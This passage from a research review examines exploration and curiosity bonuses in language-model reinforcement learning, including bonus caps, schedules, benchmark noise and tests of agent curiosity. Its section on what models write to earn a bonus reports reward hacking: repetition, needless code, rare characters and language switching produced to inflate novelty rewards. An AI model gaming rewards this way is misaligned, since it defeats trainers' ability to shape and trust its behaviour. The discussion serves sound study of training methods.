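A model can also agree with people's average ratings without matching how much those ratings vary. For each problem, the researchers measured how far a model's ratings would have to shift, on average, to match the distribution of human ratings. Two random halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model was 12.4 points from the human ratings, and the other eleven models were between 15.6 and 21.9 points away. A pool of three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3 was 9.1 points away, about the same as the distance between the two human halves. Pools chosen using some of the problems did equally well on the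 rest. A trainer who wants ratings as varied as people's could therefore combine several models.

The more serious mismatch between models and people concerns difficulty. A typical person's ratings of interest and difficulty were only moderately related, with an average $R^2$ of 0.47. For the reasoning models it was 0.9 or higher, and only two of the twelve models were below 0.80. A judge that rates problems as interesting largely when they are hard adds little to a curriculum that already selects for difficulty. Learning progress and the proposer's rewards already account for difficulty without a judge.

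Models and people also gave different reasons for finding a problem interesting. The researchers asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much various qualities, such as a simple and elegant statement, make a problem interesting to them. For each quality, the contestants' answers ranged from unimportant to very important. Most models, asked 50 times, chose the same one or two levels nearly every time.

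OMNI's judge has an easier task than rating competition problems. It needs to recognize that collecting three pieces of wood is much like collecting two, which a model can do without sharing anyone's taste. Disagreement about taste matters more when the judge must choose among tasks that are all new, as in OMNI-EPIC, where a model also writes the tasks.

Mishra and colleagues also tested problems written by models. Three models wrote 90 competition problems, the researchers removed the invalid ones, and 30 new participants rated the rest without knowing where they came from. Each model's problems received an average rating of about 60 out of 100, so people did find many of them engaging. But the models were poor at predicting which ones. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the human ratings ($R^2$ of about 0.11), and with so few ratings even that could be chance. A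 model that agreed well with people about human-written problems was no more likely to agree with them about these.

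## Setting the size of a bonus and judging whether it helped

A bonus that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large teaches the model to prefer unusual answers to correct ones. Trainers look for a size in between, mostly by trial and error, then have to judge whether any gain is real. Many reported gains are only two or three percentage points, on tests with as few as 30 problems.

### How an added reward can change the best behaviour

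Reward shaping means adding rewards to speed up learning. Its basic theory comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). In lecture slides on that paper, Klassen (2016) uses a bicycle example to show how added rewards can favor the wrong behavior. The bicycle has to pass through a few positions to reach a goal. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer then adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so each trip forward and back earns a net 1 point. A rider who goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one who heads for the goal.

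Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng and colleagues proved that a designer can avoid this by giving every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and paying only for changes in potential:

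$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count (nearly always 1 for language models, which means no discount). In the bicycle example, the potential rises by 3 with each position. A move back now loses an extra 3 points, so a trip forward and back loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything. Along any route, the changes in potential cancel except for the potentials at the two ends, which are the same for every route. Every route's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best route stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any change that doesn't come from a potential in this way may make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

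Novelty bonuses are not potential-based, and a potential-based bonus would have no effect in GRPO. Its sum over a whole answer is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Any bonus that affects a GRPO update can therefore also change which answers are best.

In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Forbes and colleagues show how to convert any intrinsic reward for games into a safe one. As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains, the agent collects its intrinsic rewards as it goes and loses the whole sum at the last step. An agent that has found the best policy has nothing to gain by exploiting the bonus. GRPO would cancel this version too, because it uses a single total for each answer, and the bonus adds nothing to that total.

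The classical guarantee is also limited to a fixed potential, whereas novelty shrinks as the learner trains (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). Language-model trainers therefore accept that a bonus changes the objective, and they restrain the change with caps, schedules and filters.

### Capping the bonus

An uncapped perplexity bonus can easily outweigh correctness. Suppose correct answers score +1 and wrong ones −1, and the trainer adds the average surprisal to that score. A wrong answer with a surprisal of 3 nats then scores +2, while a correct one with a surprisal of 0.1 nats scores +1.1.

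CDE, the perplexity-bonus method from Dai and colleagues, prevents this by tying the largest possible bonus to the size of the correctness reward $r$:

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right)$$

$B$ is the average surprisal, $\alpha$ scales it, $\kappa$ sets the cap, and $\omega_t$ is a weight that the trainer can change during training. In the main runs, $\kappa$ was 3 and $\alpha$ was 1. The table shows the resulting rewards with $\omega_t = 1$.

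| Average surprisal | Correct answer, $r = 1$ | Wrong answer, $r = -1$ | Wrong answer, $r = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0 |

With scores of +1 and −1, no wrong answer can earn more than a correct one, and confident mistakes earn less than hesitant ones, as Dai and colleagues intended. If wrong answers score 0, however, the cap on their bonus is also zero, so every mistake earns the same reward and confident errors carry no extra penalty. Plain GRPO produces identical advantages under both scoring schemes, so the choice between them makes no difference until the trainer adds the bonus.

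Scoring wrong answers 0 does have the benefit that a group with no correct answers produces no update, so novelty alone never decides what the model learns from it. If wrong answers score −1 instead, novelty alone can decide the update in such a group, and an unusual wrong answer can gain probability even when another answer in the group is correct. Suppose a group has eight rollouts, with one correct answer, one wrong answer at the cap and six wrong answers with almost no surprisal. Their rewards are 1, −0.67 and six times −1, with a mean of −0.71. The unusual wrong answer is slightly above the mean, so its normalized advantage is about +0.06 and training makes it more likely.

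The cap may also give many answers the same bonus early in training, even when their surprisal differs. The average surprisal of a model's answers is about equal to its policy entropy, which was 0.37 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning. A typical answer from a model like that would reach the cap of 0.33.

$\kappa$ divides the reward in the formula above, but in the paper's proof it multiplies the reward and has to be below 1. Anyone who copies the method should check which convention they are using, because a value of 0.5 in the formula above would allow a bonus of 2, enough to turn −1 into +1.

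MERCI, the count-based method from Zhang and colleagues, applies its cap to the advantage $A$:

$$A' = \begin{cases} \min\big(A + \gamma E,\; (1+\alpha)A\big) & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\ \min\big(A + \gamma E,\; (1-\alpha)A\big) & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

$E$ is the number of standard deviations by which an answer's bonus exceeds the group's average, or zero if the bonus is below average. The weight of the bonus, $\gamma$, was at most 0.4 in the mathematics runs with GRPO, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. With $\gamma$ at 0.4, a correct answer with an advantage of +1 gets +1.2 if $E$ is 0.5. If $E$ is 2, it gets +1.5, though it would get +1.8 without the cap. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.8 if $E$ is 0.5. If $E$ is 2, it gets −0.5, though it would get −0.2 without the cap. An advantage of 0 stays 0.

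This cap applies after the group comparison, so a wrong answer in a mixed group always keeps a negative advantage, and it makes no difference whether wrong answers get −1 or 0.

### Reducing the bonus during training

A cap limits the bonus on each answer, but a small bonus that never ends keeps rewarding the model for not settling on anything. Dai and colleagues tested this by training the same model with four schedules for the bonus weight $\omega_t$. Their staircase schedule keeps the bonus strong at first and then removes it abruptly. The table shows mean accuracy over four mathematics tests and pass@16 on three of them, in percent.

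| Schedule | Mean accuracy | Pass@16, AMC 2023 | Pass@16, AIME 2024 | Pass@16, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 | 91.1 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
| Constant bonus | 48.2 | 84.6 | 39.0 | 36.2 |
| Linear decrease | 48.7 | 91.9 | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| Cosine decrease | 49.7 | 90.0 | 44.9 | 40.7 |
| Abrupt cut-off | 50.6 | 89.2 | 48.5 | 40.3 |

The constant bonus did not change mean accuracy, and it lowered pass@16 (the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts) on all three tests, although an exploration bonus is meant to raise it. Policy entropy fluctuated throughout that run. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model needs strong exploration early on and then a period without any bonus, and that gentler schedules weaken the bonus too soon.

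The case for reducing the bonus is fairly convincing, since all three decreasing schedules beat the constant one. The ranking among the three is less certain, because the paper gives only one score per schedule, with no range.

MERCI's bonus weight rises for the first 10 steps and then falls along a cosine curve, reaching a tenth of its maximum at step 200. The main GRPO runs ended at step 120, when the weight was still about 44% of its maximum. MERCI therefore never had a final period without a bonus, which worked best for CDE, and nobody has tested whether one would help MERCI. CDE's other bonus, the disagreement between value heads, had no schedule. It probably needs a schedule less, because the disagreement shrinks by itself as the heads see more data.

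### What models write to earn a bonus

When a bonus has too few limits, models find easy ways to earn it. Zhang and colleagues list meaningless repetition, unnecessary code blocks and rare characters that the model produces only to raise its count bonus. In their survey, Yang and colleagues compare such behaviour to that of a boat-racing agent that circled a small area to collect the same items repeatedly instead of finishing the race. They argue that every extra term in a reward gives the model something new to exploit.

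MERCI passes each answer through three filters before computing its bonus. The first keeps only the tokens with the highest novelty estimates, the top 30% in mathematics and the top 20% for database queries. The second keeps only runs of neighbouring tokens, on the theory that an isolated high estimate is usually noise and a new idea takes several words. The third removes irrelevant text, such as Python code that the model cannot run.

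Suppose a ten-token answer has novelty estimates of 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. Without filters, the bonus is the square root of their average, or 0.67. If the first filter keeps the top half, five tokens remain. If the next keeps only runs of at least three, the fourth, fifth and sixth tokens remain, and the bonus drops to 0.49 because the removed tokens count as zero in the average. If those three tokens are code and another filter removes code, the bonus drops to zero.

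Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the paper's reported averages over six mathematics tests, in percent.

| Version | Mean@k | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a bonus | 40.5 | 65.8 |
| MERCI | 42.2 | 67.4 |
| Without the two filters on novelty estimates | 41.2 | 65.6 |
| Without the filter for irrelevant text | 38.9 | 63.8 |
| Bonus at every token instead of one per answer | 39.3 | 63.2 |

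With the novelty bonus but without the filter for irrelevant text, the model did worse than with no bonus. This is the paper's clearest evidence that how a trainer limits a novelty bonus can matter more than the bonus itself.

That filter is also the hardest to apply to other tasks, because someone has to decide in advance what counts as irrelevant. Code is useless in a mathematics answer when the model cannot run it, but users of a general assistant often ask for code. Zhang and colleagues treat the filter as optional and say it can vary by task. A fixed list also misses tricks nobody anticipated, such as the language switching that earned a diversity reward in DARLING's experiments.

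### What a few points are worth on a small test

CDE's 2.5-point gain in mean accuracy on a 30-problem AIME, from 21% to 23.5%, equals three quarters of a problem per attempt. Averaging over 16 attempts reduces the noise, but random variation in the sampled answers alone could still give the difference a standard error of up to 2.7 points. The real error is smaller, because a model answers some problems correctly every time and others never, and those problems add no noise.

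MERCI's 10-point gain in pass@256 on the 2025 AIME is only three more problems solved, 18 instead of 15. In the most favourable case, the model with the bonus solved the same 15 problems and three more. If the two models were equally good, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the same model solved all three problems on which they differed.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of noise by testing nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines which answers the software draws. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in single-attempt accuracy. The upper figure probably describes the gap between high and low runs, since random draws on 30 problems cannot produce a standard deviation much above 9. Either way, a single evaluation cannot detect a gain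 of two or three points. They recommend averaging at least 10 runs.

When the group ran the same models on five computing clusters, accuracy on the 2024 AIME also varied, by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Changing the temperature shifted scores by up to 15 points. A baseline score copied from another paper is therefore a poor comparison, even if both papers used the same test.

CDE and MERCI both average over at least 16 answers per problem on the AIME, which removes most of the noise in testing but not the noise in training. Training runs with different seeds produce different models, and Gao and colleagues saw scores vary by about five points between runs on their hardest puzzles. CDE's gain on all four of its tests is encouraging, but the tests all used the same trained model, so one lucky run could raise every score.

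Scores can also differ within a single paper. In CDE's main results, the perplexity bonus raised pass@16 on the 2025 AIME by 3.3 points, but in its comparison of schedules the same setting raised it by 1.1 points.

The choice of settings adds a further bias. Dai and colleagues compare schedules and report the main result on the same four tests, so the best schedule may lead partly by luck. If four schedules were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would on average be about one point too high.

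### Baselines, computing time and other subjects

A bonus can look good because it was compared with a weak baseline. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published models under identical conditions and found that many reported gains disappeared. Reinforcement learning gave little or no statistically significant improvement to models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. It gave larger gains to base models such as Qwen2.5-Math, the kind of model MERCI used. Several models trained with reinforcement learning did much worse on the newer 2025 AIME, so they may have overfitted to older tests.

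MERCI's results show how much the baseline matters. GRPO with the bonus and DAPO without any bonus both reached a mean accuracy of 42.2%. Switching from GRPO to DAPO therefore helped as much as adding the bonus to GRPO, although adding the bonus to DAPO brought a further 2.7 points. In the retrained comparison of entropy methods, Info-GRPO beat GRPO by only 0.2 points on one starting model and by as much as 4 on another, so a result from one starting model is weak evidence about another.

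Computing time is harder to match. MERCI keeps a second copy of the language model in memory and trains its counting network on extra answers before reinforcement learning begins. A fair baseline would get the same resources, for example through larger groups of rollouts, which more often produce a useful update on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues did run GRPO for 260 steps instead of 120, but this raised its mean accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.0%, below the 42.2% MERCI reached after 120 steps.

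The length of a training run can also determine whether a bonus appears to help. In Dai and colleagues' runs, accuracy at first rose more slowly with the bonus than without it, then moved ahead, so a short trial would have made the bonus look harmful. Comparing whole training curves avoids this problem, as long as nobody picks the step at which their own method looks best.

A setting that works in mathematics may not work elsewhere. For database queries, Zhang and colleagues used a maximum weight of 0.1 instead of 0.4. On Spider, the test set from outside the training data, the bonus raised single-answer accuracy by 3.3 points with GRPO but by only 0.5 with DAPO. Yang and colleagues note that most of these methods use fixed settings, which may not suit other tasks or later stages of training.

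### A checklist for trainers

- Before training, work out the reward and the advantage by hand for a confident wrong answer, a strange wrong answer and a group in which every answer is wrong.
- During training, log how many answers reach the cap, and regularly read the answers that earn the largest bonuses.
- Reduce the bonus to zero before the end, and keep training for a while without it.
- Give the baseline the same computing time and the same number of tuning runs, and include a stronger one such as DAPO.
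- Train each version at least three times, and test each model at least ten times on the same hardware and software.
- Choose settings on one set of problems and report results on another, including some from a different subject.
- State the gain in number of problems as well as in percent, for both mean@k and pass@k.

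## Testing whether a trained model is curious

A higher score or a wider range of answers does not show that a model is curious. A model can write eight different solutions to a problem without trying to find anything out. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that today's language-model agents, which act through tools such as a command line, explore by drawing varied samples from a fixed distribution, and that the word "curiosity" should be kept for something more demanding.

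### Five conditions

Amayuelas and colleagues judge the whole system, which consists of the language model, a component that makes predictions, storage that persists beyond a single session, and a rule for choosing actions. They call the system curious if it meets the first four conditions, and curious in an open-ended way if it also meets the fifth.

- Predict the environment: the system predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, as opposed to what it will write itself.
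- Update from interaction: the predictions improve during the episode because of what the system has just observed, not because of earlier training or a retrieved document.
- Act to learn: the system chooses actions partly by how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
- Retain the improvement: the improvement outlasts the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once.
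- Choose what to investigate: the system decides for itself what is worth predicting.

Their example is an agent studying a new material. A stochastic explorer generates varied hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment and runs the most informative one. If two hypotheses predict the same melting point but disagree about whether the material conducts electricity, it measures conductivity.

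The definition is stricter than ordinary usage in reinforcement learning. For example, random network distillation, one of the most successful exploration methods for games, does not predict what an action will do, so it fails the first condition if the condition is read literally.

### Why a perplexity bonus does not qualify

Amayuelas and colleagues say that CDE's perplexity bonus and CoVo's curiosity term fail the first condition because both measure the model's own text. An improbable sentence in a proof earns a bonus even if the model learns nothing about the world from it. They accept that varied output can help keep a search from getting stuck, but they consider this separate from curiosity.

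The same objection applies to bonuses based on counting past answers or comparing the answers in a group. In mathematics training, the only thing outside the model that responds to it is the program that checks the final answer, so a bonus that met the first condition would have to involve predictions of that program's result. CDE's other bonus, which Amayuelas and colleagues do not discuss, comes close because it compares value heads that predict the reward. But these heads belong to PPO's critic, which is not used after training, so the finished model has no such predictions to act on.

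They also reject two kinds of agent that look more promising. Some agents store reflections on their failures or build a library of reusable code, but they don't score predictions about the environment, so expected learning cannot guide their choices. Systems for automated discovery, such as AlphaEvolve, choose their own subgoals, but they fail the fifth condition because people define the problem and the measure of success.

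### WorldLLM, a system that comes close

As an example of a system that meets the first four conditions, Amayuelas and colleagues cite the work of Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*. It has three parts. The Statistician is a small language model, Phi-3-mini, that predicts what will happen next in a text game, given the current situation, an action and a list of hypotheses in plain English. The Scientist, which uses the same language model, proposes better hypotheses. The Experimenter, a small separate network, plays the game and earns the Statistician's surprise as its reward:

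$$r = -\ln P(s' \mid s, a, H)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ what happened next and $H$ the current hypotheses.

In the game, water turns a seed into a plant, a grown plant feeds a small herbivore, and two grown plants feed a big one. In each of a run's 400 rounds, the Experimenter plays, and the Scientist then proposes five revisions of the hypotheses. The system scores a revision by how probable it makes the 150 latest observations. It always accepts a better revision and sometimes accepts a worse one. The chance of accepting a worse one shrinks as the drop in total log-probability grows, and is 14% for a drop of 2. The language model's weights do not change.

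The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct outcome was among the Statistician's three most probable predictions, averaged over eight runs. "Progress by event type" measures learning progress separately for six kinds of event that the researchers defined by hand.

| Experimenter's reward | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a big herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hypotheses at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
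| Random actions | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| Surprise | 74 | 2 | 29 |
| Learning progress | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Progress by event type | 40 | 2 | 8 |

Rewarding surprise worked better than rewarding learning progress, the opposite of the result on the half-random grid in *Curiosity-Critic*. The game has no randomness to keep a surprise-seeking agent occupied, and its more complex events have longer descriptions, to which a language model assigns lower probability anyway. Levy and colleagues do not expect surprise to increase with complexity in this way in more complex environments. The plain learning-progress reward was too noisy, and the Experimenter that received it spent most of its time moving around.

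WorldLLM clearly predicts its environment and updates those predictions, but it meets the other two conditions less well. The Experimenter seeks surprise, which Amayuelas and colleagues accept as a measure of expected improvement, although random noise, such as television static, stays surprising without leading to improvement. The hypotheses persist, but the Scientist revises them using only the latest round, so it can lose what it learned earlier. When Levy and colleagues changed the wording of the game's observations, accuracy on all three growing events fell to zero.

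The Experimenter also chooses every action, so the experiment shows that a curious system can contain a language model, but not that the language model itself can be curious. Amayuelas and colleagues also cite SENSEI and AutoDiscovery. AutoDiscovery measures how much an experiment on real data changes a model's belief in a hypothesis, and steers its search toward hypotheses that produce large changes. In all three systems, people set the domain or decided what counts as interesting, so none fully meets the fifth condition.

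### Four behavioural tests

Readers can check WorldLLM against the conditions by looking at its design, but in an ordinary assistant any predictive component would be hidden in the network. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test for each of the first four conditions. They say that curiosity "has not been demonstrated" in a system that has not taken these tests.

For the first condition, the agent states what it expects an action to do, and the tester compares this with what happens. For the second, the agent's predictions on new cases must improve after a controlled set of observations, and by more than those of an agent that did not receive those observations. For the fourth, the tester clears the context. Accuracy should persist if the agent keeps its stored state and disappear if the tester wipes that too.

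A capable model could pass the first test using general knowledge and the second through ordinary in-context learning, and a file of notes might be enough to pass the fourth. The test for acting to learn is harder because the agent must prefer the more informative action when several have similar value for the task, and this preference must disappear when the tester removes the intrinsic signal.

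A tester could run it with a simulated device that has three commands. The first always prints the same line. The second always prints the same color, either red or green, which is fixed when the device is built but unknown to the agent. The third prints red or green at random on every call. The table gives the expected surprise of each call and the information it provides about the device, both in nats.

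| Command | Surprise, first call | Surprise, second call | Information, first call | Information, second call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed colour | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Random colour | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

1. Tell the agent how the three commands work, and give it a task that requires one call to any of them, such as keeping the device awake while a file copies.
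2. In some trials, dictate the command, and confirm that the agent completes the task equally often with each.
3. In 200 other trials, let the agent choose, with a new device each time and the commands' names and order shuffled.
4. Repeat the free trials with a twin agent that lacks the intrinsic signal. For a language model trained with a bonus, the twin is a model trained from the same starting point without it, ideally with several training runs of each.

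An agent that chooses at random will pick the fixed-colour command about 67 times in 200, and usually between 54 and 80. If the agent picks it 120 times and its twin about 67, the signal produced the preference. If the twin also picks it 120 times, the preference came from something else, such as a habit learned from text about careful engineers. An agent that seeks surprise would split its choices between the two colour commands, and if allowed a second call on the same device, it would switch to the random-colour command.

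The test equalises the value of the three commands by making the information useless for the task. An assistant that ignores it may just be efficient, so failing the test does not show that the assistant would fail to investigate when the answer mattered.

### Learning within the context window

Amayuelas and colleagues consider three objections to their argument. The most serious is that models already learn from interaction through in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the text in the prompt. They concede that this could satisfy the first two conditions. But it does not make the model choose actions for what it would learn from them, and the improvement disappears when the text leaves the context window. They add that no change to prompting or sampling can fix either problem.

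That last claim seems too strong. WorldLLM's language model is also frozen, and the system improves its predictions by editing the prompt. An agent told to save its hypotheses in a file and run the experiment that best distinguishes them would closely resemble the paper's own example of a curious agent. Whether current models follow such instructions well would need to be tested.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tested part of the idea. An in-context learner could make learning progress cheap to measure, because it updates its predictions as soon as an observation enters its context, without retraining. They froze such a learner and trained a separate policy to choose observations. One of the rewards they tried hides an observation and measures how much worse the learner then predicts everything that follows:

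$$r_t = \sum_{t' > t} \big[\ln \rho(s_{t'} \mid \text{history}) - \ln \rho(s_{t'} \mid \text{history without } s_t)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that the learner gives to the observation $s_{t'}$. Suppose the policy calls the fixed-colour command twice. After seeing the first colour, the learner gives the second a probability of 1. With the first hidden, it gives one half, so the first call earns 0.69. For the random-colour command the probability is one half either way, and the reward is zero.

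The ideal reward is the information that an observation provides about the hidden rules of the environment. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from a finite number of the learner's predictions always matches this ideal. The reward above goes wrong mainly when one state leads into the next. For example, seeing a moving ball helps the learner predict where the ball will be a moment later, so the reward counts this as progress even if the learner learned nothing about how balls move. This error disappears when each result depends only on the chosen action and the hidden rules, as in a series of separate experiments. The reward then approaches the ideal as the series gets longer.

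They ran experiments in three settings of this kind: estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements, breaking codes in the game Mastermind, and working out how potions transform stones in a game called Alchemy. In Mastermind and Alchemy without noise, a surprise reward did about as well as the learning-progress reward. They then made one colour or stone "evil", so that using it scrambled the result. After this change, the surprise reward did worse than random choice, while the learning-progress reward kept working.

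The learners were transformers trained on simulated data from the same environments. They were not general language models, whose predictions the researchers describe as often poorly calibrated. The theory also covers only part of an agent's work. A coding agent's investigation may roughly fit the favourable case, since reading a file doesn't change it, but its edits do not. The experiment supports the distinction that Amayuelas and colleagues draw, because the frozen learner made the predictions and a separately trained policy chose what to observe.

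### Agents that find the answer and ignore it

One objection is that agents with tools already interact with an environment when they run commands, read the results and adjust. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that interaction is necessary for curiosity but not sufficient. They cite *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments on environmental curiosity, the ability to recognise and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant.

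Engländer and colleagues placed the complete solution to each task where the agent would probably come across it. On Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software), it was a file called solution.sh in the working directory. On AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps), the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". They recorded how often the agent saw the file or command and how often it then used it. Their interaction@k is the counterpart of pass@k for using the solution. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task used it, the value is

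$$\text{interaction@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. With two such attempts out of ten, interaction@1 is 20% and interaction@5 is 78%. The table gives the share of single attempts that saw the solution, then the share that used it, in percent.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81 / 37 | 98 / 17 | 98 / 0.5 |
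| GLM-4.7 | 79 / 50 | 53 / 6 | 100 / 0.3 |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned | 80 / 50 | 94 / 15 | 91 / 6 |

The Terminal-Bench figures are inflated because the prompt told the agent to investigate every file it discovered. With a plain prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution in 23% of attempts instead of 37%. The more directive prompt also raised its score on the original benchmark, which has no planted solutions, from 40.0% to 44.5%, so investigating files helps with ordinary tasks too.

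Engländer and colleagues checked whether the agents left the solution unused because they suspected a trap. A language model read the reasoning that followed each discovery and found no case of an agent rejecting the solution out of suspicion. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of the agents that left the solution alone never mentioned it. Both findings cover only what the agents wrote in the three turns after the discovery. Sending gpt-oss-120b a message asking it to reflect when the file first appeared raised its use of the solution from 37% to 53%, which is a stronger sign that the agents had failed to notice it.

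Changing the sampling temperature between 0 and 1 had almost no effect on the use of discovered solutions, which fits the argument that varied sampling and curiosity are separate. More reasoning increased their use substantially. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it discovered at its lowest reasoning setting and 46% at its highest. On SWE-Bench, adding a dedicated file-editing tool raised the model's success rate from 46.9% to 50.9% but lowered its use of the solution from 17% to 11%, perhaps because the agent went straight to editing.

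The choice of training tasks also affected how often a model used planted solutions. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on either AppWorld tasks alone or a broader set of command-line tasks, then tested both versions on AppWorld with solutions planted. The narrow version solved more tasks in one attempt (44% against 35%) but slightly fewer in ten (66% against 69%), and it was less likely to use the solution at least once in ten attempts (27% against 42%). Entropy collapse in reward training has a similar effect. Three attempts to teach the missing behaviour through worked examples failed, and the group did not try an exploration bonus.

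Nobody asked the agents to predict anything, although Amayuelas and colleagues read these results as evidence that tool-using agents do not measurably improve their predictions. The agents routinely used command output they were looking for but did not respond to things they were not looking for. The measure also cannot distinguish curiosity from willingness to use a leaked answer, and a developer may have good reason to train that willingness out of a model. The three models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently, especially if they reason for longer.

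### Weight updates during training

The remaining reply is that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so the model does learn from its environment. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that these updates happen across training episodes, whereas a curious agent has to revise its predictions during an investigation and act on the revision.

This is convincing for an assistant whose weights stay fixed after release. It is less convincing as a judgment about training, because a whole training run can also count as one long investigation in which each update affects what the model tries next. A run could use a bonus that meets every condition and still produce a model that never investigates anything once its weights are fixed. Training on many unfamiliar environments, an approach known as meta-reinforcement learning, could teach a model to investigate within a single episode even if the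 only reward is for finishing tasks.

### Questions in conversation

A chat assistant can usually investigate only the person it is talking to. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, studied assistants' questions in four public collections of conversations. They counted a question as curious if it reveals a gap in knowledge, looks for causes, opens up alternatives, prompts reflection, brings in another viewpoint or explores what would happen if conditions changed. They did not count requests for missing details, questions about format or offers to continue.

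A language model labelled between 17% and 28% of the questions as curious, and it agreed with human annotators 92% of the time. One of the four collections, OASST1, contains replies that people wrote in the role of the assistant, so only the other three are evidence about models, and those models are mostly old.

The researchers paired each curious question with a similar ordinary one and compared the users' next messages. In the three collections with real models, the share of users who expressed curiosity was 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points higher after a curious question. But when they followed conversations over five turns, the difference was negative for the first three turns and reached only 1.4 points in favour of curious questions at the fifth. They find the late change encouraging, but the two analyses give opposite results even for the first reply, so the effect may depend on the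 method. Users who were already interested may also prompt models to ask better questions.

In a separate study, 50 people compared a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curious question as replies to the same message. They mostly preferred the direct answer, though they more often said the curious question would make them want to keep exploring. They agreed that 18 of the 93 curious questions were useful and that 39 were not, and they disagreed about the rest.

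This classification measures how much a question encourages the user to think. That is valuable in a tutor, but it is nearly the reverse of what Amayuelas and colleagues mean by curiosity. The classification counts "What topic should this be about?" as ordinary, although the model lacks the answer and will use it, and "What assumptions are you making?" as curious, even if the model ignores the reply. Borah and colleagues say that they measure behaviour and do not attribute an inner state to the model. A test closer to the five conditions would have the model predict the user's answer, then check whether its next message depends on the answer the user gives.

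### Curiosity across cultures

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025), compares models' questions with those of people in different countries. The researchers took questions on 16 topics that users in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers, then told six language models to write questions as if they came from each country. Their framework, CUEST, compares the style of the questions, the topics that each country prefers, and the vocabulary associated with theories of cultural difference.

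The models' questions were more open-ended than people's and varied less from country to country, with a standard deviation of 0.029 on the style measures against 0.079 for people. Their style was closest to people's for Western countries. Llama-3-8B was closest overall, and GPT-5 was furthest. Llama-3-8B's topic rankings correlated weakly with people's (0.17), and the other five models' rankings correlated negatively. But people on an anonymous website are not a representative sample of their countries, and machine translation may have altered the style of their questions.

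The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions from Brazil, the United Kingdom and the Philippines. The best results came from training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on Reddit questions that each followed an invented conversational remark. This reduced the difference from human style by up to half. To test whether the model would ask questions unprompted, they gave it 70 remarks, such as one about football match rituals in Brazil, and told it only that it was a curious agent. The adapter version asked a question 75% of the time, a fully retrained version did so 20% of the time, and the original model never did.

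The change in behaviour is large, but the training examples had the same form as the test, a remark followed by a question. The test also ended after one round, so it measured whether the model asks a question but not whether it uses the answer.

Fine-tuning also helped with questions about culture. On a test of everyday knowledge of customs, the original model scored 48.5%. It scored 49.6% when it wrote and answered its own questions before deciding, and 56.2% when the fine-tuned version wrote the questions. The gain was smaller on a second test (64.7% to 68.2%) and under one point on a third. The model received no outside information because it answered its own questions in every case, so the improvement came from better use of what it already knew.

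## What dispositions exploration rewards may leave in an assistant

A model can fail every test of curiosity and still carry habits from its exploration bonus into ordinary use. When asked to correct one formula in a spreadsheet, an assistant in the habit of considering alternatives might notice the same error in another column and mention it, while one in the habit of being unusual might replace a simple formula with an obscure one. Either habit would be a disposition, meaning a tendency that persists across situations, including ones unlike training.

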